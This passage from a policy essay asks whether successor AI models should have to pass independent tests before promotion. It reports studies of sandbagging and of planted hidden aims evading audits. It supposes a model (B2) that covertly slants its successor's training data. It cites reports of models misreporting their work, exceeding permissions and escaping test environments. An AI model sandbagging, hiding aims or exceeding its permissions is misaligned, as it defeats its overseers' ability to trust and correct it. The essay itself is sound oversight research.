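In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some normal models. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider this training more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

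Removing sandbagging may be enough for the gate. The evaluator could set aside 16 of the sealed tasks, train copies of A and B on the solutions to those tasks, and score the copies on the other 284. If A's copy improves much more than B's, the board should doubt that B's original lead was real. The copies are different models with different hashes, so their scores show what A and B can do, not how they will behave.

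The evidence for this method is limited to one team of detectors, tests with clear right answers, and sandbaggers that people had trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might be harder to restore. Detection from the outside may also be getting harder. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI did not report that Astra did this on its own initiative.

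### Searches for planted aims

A hidden aim is harder to test for than a hidden ability, because the evaluator may not know what to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

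With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had a second model generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that gave access to the models' internal workings helped less, and one reduced the rate to 22.3 percent. The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80 percent of runs on models that had learned it from written descriptions, but the tool helped little with models that had learned it from examples. An evaluator cannot know in advance which of these two kinds of planted behaviour a real hidden aim would resemble.

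The 58 percent figure overstates what a board would learn, because the board would receive ten guesses without knowing which was right, and because every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour to find. In a second study, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. Depending on the prompt, it correctly concluded that there was no hidden quirk in only 8 to 53 percent of cases. In the others it usually reported a vague aim, such as keeping users engaged. Narrow aims are probably the hardest to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits with a fixed set of prompts never detected a planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom the model served.

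Training records can give auditors a better starting point than the model's answers do. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four human teams to find it. Three succeeded, partly by searching the training data. They also had the model's weights, while the fourth team could only prompt the model. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of the data from that of the weights or the teams' skill.

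Records help more with some problems than with others. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gave AI auditors access to a model and the data from its last stage of training. The auditors gave some of the highest risk ratings to a data set containing a backdoor, but they also gave high ratings to a harmless set of questions about proteins. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait, was the hardest to detect. This is worrying for model B because model A wrote part of B's training data. Even if the log contained every document in the batch, a reader might find nothing wrong with any of them.

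The volume of training data also makes it hard to audit. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls training-data auditing significantly underdeveloped and warns that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the data it writes for them. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose A wrote a million documents for B and 250 of them are harmful. A person who reads 1,000 at random has a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one, and might not recognise it as harmful.

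The log and the test are more useful together. If the sealed test shows that B often leaves old access rights in place, the auditors can search all million documents for that topic instead of reading a sample. If they find a suspicious batch, the log records who wrote and approved it and which checkpoint came before it. The developer can then repeat the training from that checkpoint without the batch and see whether the behaviour disappears, but this check is possible only for behaviour that someone has noticed.

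### Whether B will build better models than A

Even if B is better than A and has no hidden aim, the process that made B may not work as well next time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate claims about the final system, which they call product claims, from claims about the process that improves it. They list five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems, each with its own evidence:

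| Claim | What it would mean here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Product | B is better than A | A test on unused tasks, with an independent grader and equal budgets |
| Accumulation | Performance keeps rising from one successor to the next | The same test at each step |
| Repeatability | The process would produce another good successor from the same start | Two or more complete reruns, each with its own test |
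| Improver gain | B builds better successors than A does | A swap test |
| Compounding | The advantage in building successors itself grows | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

B's pass supports only the product claim. The head of research wants to use B to build model C, so the improver claim matters at least as much to her.

In a swap test, an earlier and a later improver work on identical copies of the same system with the same budget, and testers compare the resulting systems. For B, the developer could give one copy of a small model to A's agents and another to B's, with the same data, computing power and amount of staff help. After a week, the evaluator would test both models on sealed tasks. It should repeat the whole comparison several times, since one pair could differ by luck. Building a full model C twice would be a more direct test, but would double the cost of the twelve-week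 build.

A series of ever better models cannot replace this test. Chen and colleagues give an example with two starting systems that have the same score. Any improver would raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8, because the second is easier to improve. If the older improver worked on the first and the newer one on the second, the newer one would look eight times as good, although the two are equally able. B could likewise look better than A at improving models if it starts work on model C with better data and more computing power than A had for B.

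The number of improvements a process has accepted is even weaker evidence, because luck alone can produce several. If a developer tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, it will keep about four on average, assuming the errors in the scores are independent.

Researchers have run few swap tests, with mixed results. MetaRSI, a system that also updates its own method of improvement, added 7.2 points with the updated improver and 4.9 with the original. In a test of another system, AIDE², the improver the system discovered ended at 0.780 and the one people designed ended at 0.782, a result its developers called inconclusive. An older system, STOP, produced a better improver when it ran on GPT-4, but not when it ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. An improver's advantage may therefore depend on the model it works with, so a small swap test may not be conclusive for model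 C.

Chen and colleagues also surveyed how often researchers supply such evidence. They searched the preprint server arXiv for experiments on recursive self-improvement up to 17 October 2026 and found 90 studies that used the term for their own systems. Sixty percent of these studies tested the final system on tasks not used in selection, but only 22 percent tested the results of two or more complete reruns. Twenty-three of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets.

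The 60 percent is probably too high. An AI assistant helped with the first reading of every study, and a person independently checked a random sample of 30. The two agreed in only 67 percent of cases on whether the test tasks had been kept out of selection, which is 0.36 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much better on repeated runs, at 0.87. A third reader who settled the disagreements sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the studies in the corrected sample that used the term for their own systems, 45 percent had tested on tasks kept out of selection and 14 percent had tested repeated runs. The count of swap tests is more reliable because a second reader assessed all those comparisons separately. The survey covers published research, so it can't show what AI companies test internally.

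A swap test can show that B's agents produce higher-scoring successors than A's, but it doesn't settle whether the board can trust B's agents, because productive agents can also be careless. The evaluator should compare the two successors' violations as well as their scores.

### Two successors with the same results

Suppose the developer has two candidates, B1 and B2. Each solves 204 of the 300 sealed tasks and makes no forbidden change in 300 safety runs. Both logs are complete, every proof succeeds, and the weights match the files the evaluator tested. B1 has no hidden aim, but B2 has picked one up from data that A wrote. Whenever B2 writes training data for a successor, it slants the data so that the successor will leave old access rights in place.

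B2 did not have to deceive anyone to pass. None of the tasks required it to write training data for a successor, so the aim never affected its answers. The log does not reveal the aim either, because it accurately records that A wrote the data and that a staff member approved it.

The board could order an audit of both candidates. Suppose the auditor detects a hidden aim 58 percent of the time, the best tool's rate in AuditBench, and clears a model without one 53 percent of the time, the best result in the study of false alarms. These rates come from different experiments, and a real audit could do better or worse. At these rates, the auditor would accuse exactly one of the candidates about half the time, and that candidate would be B2 in only 61 percent of those cases.

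Having each candidate write training data for a successor would be more likely to expose B2, provided B2 does not recognise the test and the graders know what slanted data looks like. If nobody thinks of such a test, the first sign of B2's aim may be old access rights that model C fails to remove. The log would then show which of C's training data B2 had written, and the developer could rebuild C without it.

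## Whether passing should be required

A requirement can be worth having even if a few faulty models, such as B2, would still meet it. The argument that promotion should depend on passing both checks has four premises:

1. Developers should not be the only judges of their own successors.
2. The log and the sealed test catch failures that matter.
3. Those failures cost more than the delays and wrong refusals that a gate causes.
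4. Someone can enforce the requirement, even for models that never leave the company.

If any of these is false, a board may still find the checks useful, but forcing them on a developer is much harder to justify.

### Developers as judges of their own models

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI compared a successor with its incumbent and acted on the result, as a gate would require, without an outsider forcing it to.

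Customers would have disliked a model that misreported its work, so OpenAI had less to lose by being cautious than it might have. Model B is a harder case because it is better at the work its developer cares about most and perhaps slightly worse at staying within its permissions. OpenAI's record under that kind of pressure is less reassuring. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, says two employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

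A company can also change its own rules. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In November it still delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Both decisions may have been sincere, but outsiders had no say in either.

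Developers know their models better than any evaluator does. This is a good reason to keep them involved in the decision, but it doesn't justify letting them make it alone.

### Failures caught and false assurance

The checks find things that developers miss or prefer not to disclose. Public logs exposed certificates that Symantec had left out of its own account, and AISI's tests showed Astra attacking software outside its task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds some evidence that test results predict behavior in real use. Several models respected warnings less often in a test than in production, but the models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production. This supports using test scores to compare A and B more than it supports relying on either model's absolute score.

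Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to verify yet. She says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to check. If she is right, a formal pass could give a weak measurement more authority than it deserves.

Suppose 100 successors go through a gate, and ten of them have a serious fault. The gate blocks six of the ten and wrongly blocks nine of the 90 sound models. The developer then promotes four faulty models instead of ten. But staff may watch a model less carefully once it has passed. If each of the four faults then does two and a half times as much harm, the total harm is the same as it would have been without the gate.

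The board can reduce this danger by stating which claims each pass covers and by forbidding the developer to weaken its monitoring because a model has passed. Cotra's objection is strongest for claims about hidden aims and weaker for missing experiments, swapped weights or a lead that disappears on new tasks, all of which evaluators can check with existing methods.

### Delays and wrong refusals

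Suppose the test adds three weeks for each of the 100 successors, and each wrong refusal adds another six while the developer appeals or retrains. The gate then causes 354 weeks of delay and catches six faults, or 59 weeks for each fault caught. If the evaluator can prepare during training and the test adds only one week, the delay falls to about 26 weeks per fault caught. But if the test adds three weeks and only one successor in 100 has a serious fault, the delay rises to about 600 weeks per fault caught.

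Work continues during these weeks because the incumbent remains in use. Even so, a gate would not be worth the delay if the worst outcome were having to rebuild model C, which takes twelve weeks. It is easier to defend if a fault could lead agents to attack other companies, or could pass through several generations of models before anyone noticed. The developer bears the delay, but outsiders would bear much of that harm, so a developer that counts only its own losses will test too little. This is probably the best economic argument for requiring models to pass.

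OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of the burden a promotion gate would impose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring increased the computing used for the monitored work by an estimated 20 percent. A gate would need some of the same equipment, so a company that already has it would pay less.

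Smaller developers would find a required test harder to afford, since writing 300 sealed tasks costs about the same for a company of 50 people as for one of 5,000. Lawmakers could exempt them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that Anthropic's framework for federal legislation would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, still suspects the large companies of wanting barriers they define themselves, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. An exemption partly addresses his concern, but a start-up that grew past the threshold would face rules its larger rivals had helped to write.

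A developer that waits may also lose ground to one that doesn't. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. A national law would solve this problem among domestic companies but not with rivals abroad. In an essay discussed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that the United States leads China by enough to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing China down. A three-week test fits within a lead of several months, but the objection would be much stronger if the lead were only three weeks.

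Delay can also keep a model with a safety problem in use. Suppose A exceeds its permissions in 6 percent of tasks and a repaired version does so in only 1 percent. If A's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day, a three-week wait allows about 10,500 violations that the repair would have prevented. The gate therefore needs a shorter test for narrow repairs that the developer can easily undo. Someone other than the developer should decide what counts as a repair, because the developer could otherwise call every new model a repair to get the shorter test.

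### Enforcement inside a company

Outsiders can see when a company releases a new model publicly, but not when it starts using it in the agents that write its training code. Anthropic's new policy is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for alignment, security and safety work in the meantime. In the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check the dates and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches does find Anthropic's earlier disclosure of a delay credible, because it appeared in a prospectus and false statements to investors carry legal risk. A law could create the same incentive by requiring a named executive to sign a statement of which models the company is using internally, and for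 what.

An inspector could compare that statement with the hashes that machines report when they start, with the scheduler's records and with what employees say. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers. These measures would probably expose use of B on thousands of machines, because hundreds of people would know about it, but they might well miss a short trial on a few rented computers.

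Desai also argues that nobody can enforce limits on models above a capability threshold until people agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI's proposal illustrates the difficulty. The company wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published values come from internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.

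A promotion gate can partly avoid this problem, because it applies when a model takes on a new role and the test compares two models directly. The developer could still avoid the gate by calling B an update to A, so the rule should cover any file with a new hash that takes over the role, except for repairs the board has accepted as narrow.

Even visible compliance may be superficial. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its own policy. He worries that an unwilling company could easily game a required risk report. A sealed test is harder to game because the developer does not write the test.

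### Secret tasks and secret criteria

On 4 August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the decision in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. According to the report he cites, the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use, who the government's "trusted partners" are or how it reaches its conclusions.

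Londoño mainly argues that an evaluation exists to give the public a second opinion on the developer's claims, which a secret evaluation cannot do. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers are competent, and they may suspect political favour if a model passes or political hostility if it fails. He thinks the same doubts arose when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says that the administration forced Anthropic to suspend those models for nearly three weeks in June.

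The White House has a reason for some secrecy, because details of a cyber test could help an attacker. Londoño accepts this but would restrict only those details. Similarly, a sealed test keeps its tasks secret until testing ends, but the scoring rule, pass mark, evaluator's name and grounds for refusal can be public from the start. Knowing that B must gain at least two percentage points doesn't help the developer train on 300 tasks it has never seen.

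Public criteria let a developer aim for the minimum, so a badly chosen pass mark will produce models that barely meet it. But outsiders can criticise and correct public criteria, and a developer can only appeal properly against criteria it has read.

### Existing rules and proposals

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, differs from a gate. It relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and lets government bodies verify the claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are similar. The New York law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the main commitments and proposals up to the beginning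 of December 2026.

| Rule, commitment or proposal | Promotions it reaches | Evidence it asks for | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Release; some internal use, as OpenAI applies it | Companies' own disclosures, which government bodies can verify | The company |
| EU code of practice, as METR applies it | Development, internal use and release | Records throughout the model's life; access for outside evaluators, with an exception | The company |
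| White House accord | Internal controls in general | An external auditor | The company; the accord is voluntary |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Internal use and release | A safety review before each stage | Company reviewers |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Starting or continuing reinforcement learning | Tamper-proof transcripts, a written argument, access for auditors | Any one of several senior leaders |
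| Anthropic's waiting period | Use in building the next model | None, but 14 days must pass | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | Regular reviews by registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | Training, internal use, release and building the next model | Risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators | The government |

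The entry on SB 53's reach comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

The European entry relies on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a hypothetical developer might follow the EU code of practice. This framework matches the four kinds of promotion most closely. The developer runs light tests after each later phase of training, and before giving new teams access to the model, adding tools or using the model for significant internal operations. Outside evaluators get access to the most capable versions unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

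That exception could exempt so many successors that the rule would have little effect on them. The head of research claims that B is no more likely than A to act outside its permissions, which is roughly a claim that B is similarly safe. If the developer makes the comparison itself, it can skip the outside test by asserting what the test would have checked. The EU's guidelines also treat everything built from one large initial training run as the same model, so a successor made by training A further might not count as new.

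The White House accord of 29 September commits six technology companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of its compliance with the accord.

Company frameworks have moved closer to requiring a model to pass a check before it advances. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to have safeguards in place before deploying any model with High capability in a dangerous field. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The reviewers are still internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI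 Foundation's board may oversee them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists comparable internal bodies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's proposal for safety cases is the only entry in the table that specifies a protected record. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes write-once storage for agents' transcripts. That should stop agents from altering the record to hide what they did, but OpenAI would control the storage, so without outside witnesses other people would still have to trust the company. The proposed safety cases also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

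Anthropic's draft bill has the clearest power to refuse, but the threshold is high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Slanted training data of the kind B2 writes would almost certainly not qualify. The bill also requires the government to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas a gate requires the developer to show that the model has passed.

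GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September, asks governments to go further. It examines the possibility that AI systems building better AI systems could compress years of progress into months. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the GovAI paper has more than 20 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, writing in a personal capacity.

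The paper's first priority is to let governments see what is happening, through embedded auditors and compulsory reports. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models improve, how they spend their research budgets and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Promoting B to build C would presumably be such a decision.

The second priority is the ability to slow or stop the process. The proposals include concrete safety requirements for continued development and deployment, a speed limit on capabilities, monitoring of high-stakes experiments with the option to shut them down, and research on isolated networks. Governments would also share information about incidents, clarify how deterrence would work, and prepare both agreements on pace and the tools to verify them. A promotion gate would be one way to implement the safety requirements,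 and a log that foreign witnesses could sign might help verify the agreements.

The third group of proposals would prepare society for what might follow. It includes ensuring that AI follows the law, helping citizens and institutions detect and contest harmful uses, and making emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological threats, mass job losses and loss of control. Even a strict gate would leave most of this work to be done.

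### Alternatives to a gate

**Safety cases.** *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing and deploying a model, including internal deployment. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration.

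OpenAI's version has useful internal checks. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The reviewers include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.

A safety case can address questions that a fixed test leaves out. For model B, the developer would have to explain why A's training data is unlikely to have passed on a bad habit. But the developer also chooses the evidence and writes the argument, so a skilled author can make a weak case look strong. A safety case that had to include the log and the sealed results would be better than a free-form argument or a pass mark alone.

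**Limited promotion with monitoring.** The developer could let B handle 5 percent of the agents' work and increase its share if nothing went wrong. This would produce evidence from real work, which no test can fully imitate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a serious concern arising, and its staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the activity. In that hour, agents handling 10,000 tasks a day would complete about 420, including about 21 by B.

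Monitoring works well for damage that is visible and easy to undo. The harm from slanted training data is neither, because it appears only in the next model. Limited promotion is therefore better suited to ordinary internal tasks than to building model C, and it makes more sense as a stage after the test than as a replacement for it.

**Liability after harm.** Congressman Ro Khanna wants civil and criminal liability for companies whose AI does illegal things, along with a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Liability places little burden on a careful developer and lets it choose its own precautions. But a court can act only after harm, and has to trace that harm to someone's fault. That could be very hard if the fault began in data a model wrote two generations earlier. The damage could also exceed what the company can pay.

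Amodei wants liability in addition to regulation and says compliance should not protect a company from claims. On that view, passing a gate shouldn't excuse a developer that knew of a fault the test had missed. The log would help both sides in such a case by showing what the developer knew and when.

**Limits on pace.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal waiting period before a frontier model may help build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a proposed length of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities, with a limit that could rise as safeguards improve.

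Regulators could impose a waiting period without judging whether a model is good, so they could do it before the science of testing matures. But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to test the model. Anthropic's 14 days would run out a week before B's three-week test was over, whereas 60 days would leave time for the test and an appeal. Some lawmakers consider any such limit too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

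None of the alternatives replaces the gate for a model that will build its successor. Faults are hardest to see and reverse when such a model is promoted, and the argument for requiring it to pass is strongest there. Monitoring and liability are probably enough for a summarising tool or a routine change to a public model.

### If the board refuses model B

Suppose B passes the research test but fails on permissions. The registered rule allows B's violation rate to exceed A's by at most two percentage points, measured at the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval for the increase. In 2,000 runs each, A exceeds its permissions 120 times and B 170 times. The measured increase is 2.5 points, and the upper end of the interval is about 3.8.

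The evaluator reports this result and the promotion board applies the rule. If every member has a veto, as in OpenAI's proposal, the head of research can keep a seat on the board, because she could block B but not promote it on her own. At least one member with a veto should have no ties to the company. Where the law requires the gate, the board should also send its decision to the regulator, so that management cannot quietly overrule it.

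The developer may appeal to a panel that includes neither board members nor the evaluator. The developer can argue that the harness was faulty, that graders misjudged runs or that the board departed from the registered rule, but not that a competitor is about to release a model. Suppose the panel finds that both models saw an outdated list of permissions in some runs. Graders who don't know which model produced which run then judge all of them again, and the totals fall to 110 for A and 130 for B. The increase is now one point, but the upper end of the interval is still about 2.2, so the refusal stands.

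The developer will want to test again. Repeat tests give B more chances to pass by luck, so the panel should count each one against the error budget. The panel might allow one new test with 6,000 runs per model and an error rate of 2.5 percent. If the violation rates stayed the same, the upper end would be about 1.85 points and B would pass.

The developer could also retrain B, much as OpenAI hoped to do with the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. The retrained model would have a new hash and count as a new successor. It would need new sealed tasks and would have to retake both parts of the test, because training that reduces violations may also make the model worse at research.

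While the appeal runs, A stays in use. Researchers may study B in an isolated environment, but B may not write code or data for model C. The refusal, the reasons and any dissent go into the log.

Stopping a model in an emergency should be much easier than promoting one. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes an OpenAI system that can halt further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. After an agent gained limited internet access on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Any on-duty member of the safety team at model B's developer should be able to order such a halt without asking the board. An evaluator who sees a danger also needs a direct way to reach someone who can order a halt, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear escalation mechanisms for this purpose.

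An emergency could also call for using B before it has passed, for example if attackers were exploiting a flaw in A that B did not have. The developer should first try to switch A off or return to the model before it. If neither is possible, the board's outside member and the head of safety could jointly approve B for seven days, with full monitoring, no access to model C's training and immediate notice to the regulator. The approval would then lapse unless B had passed.
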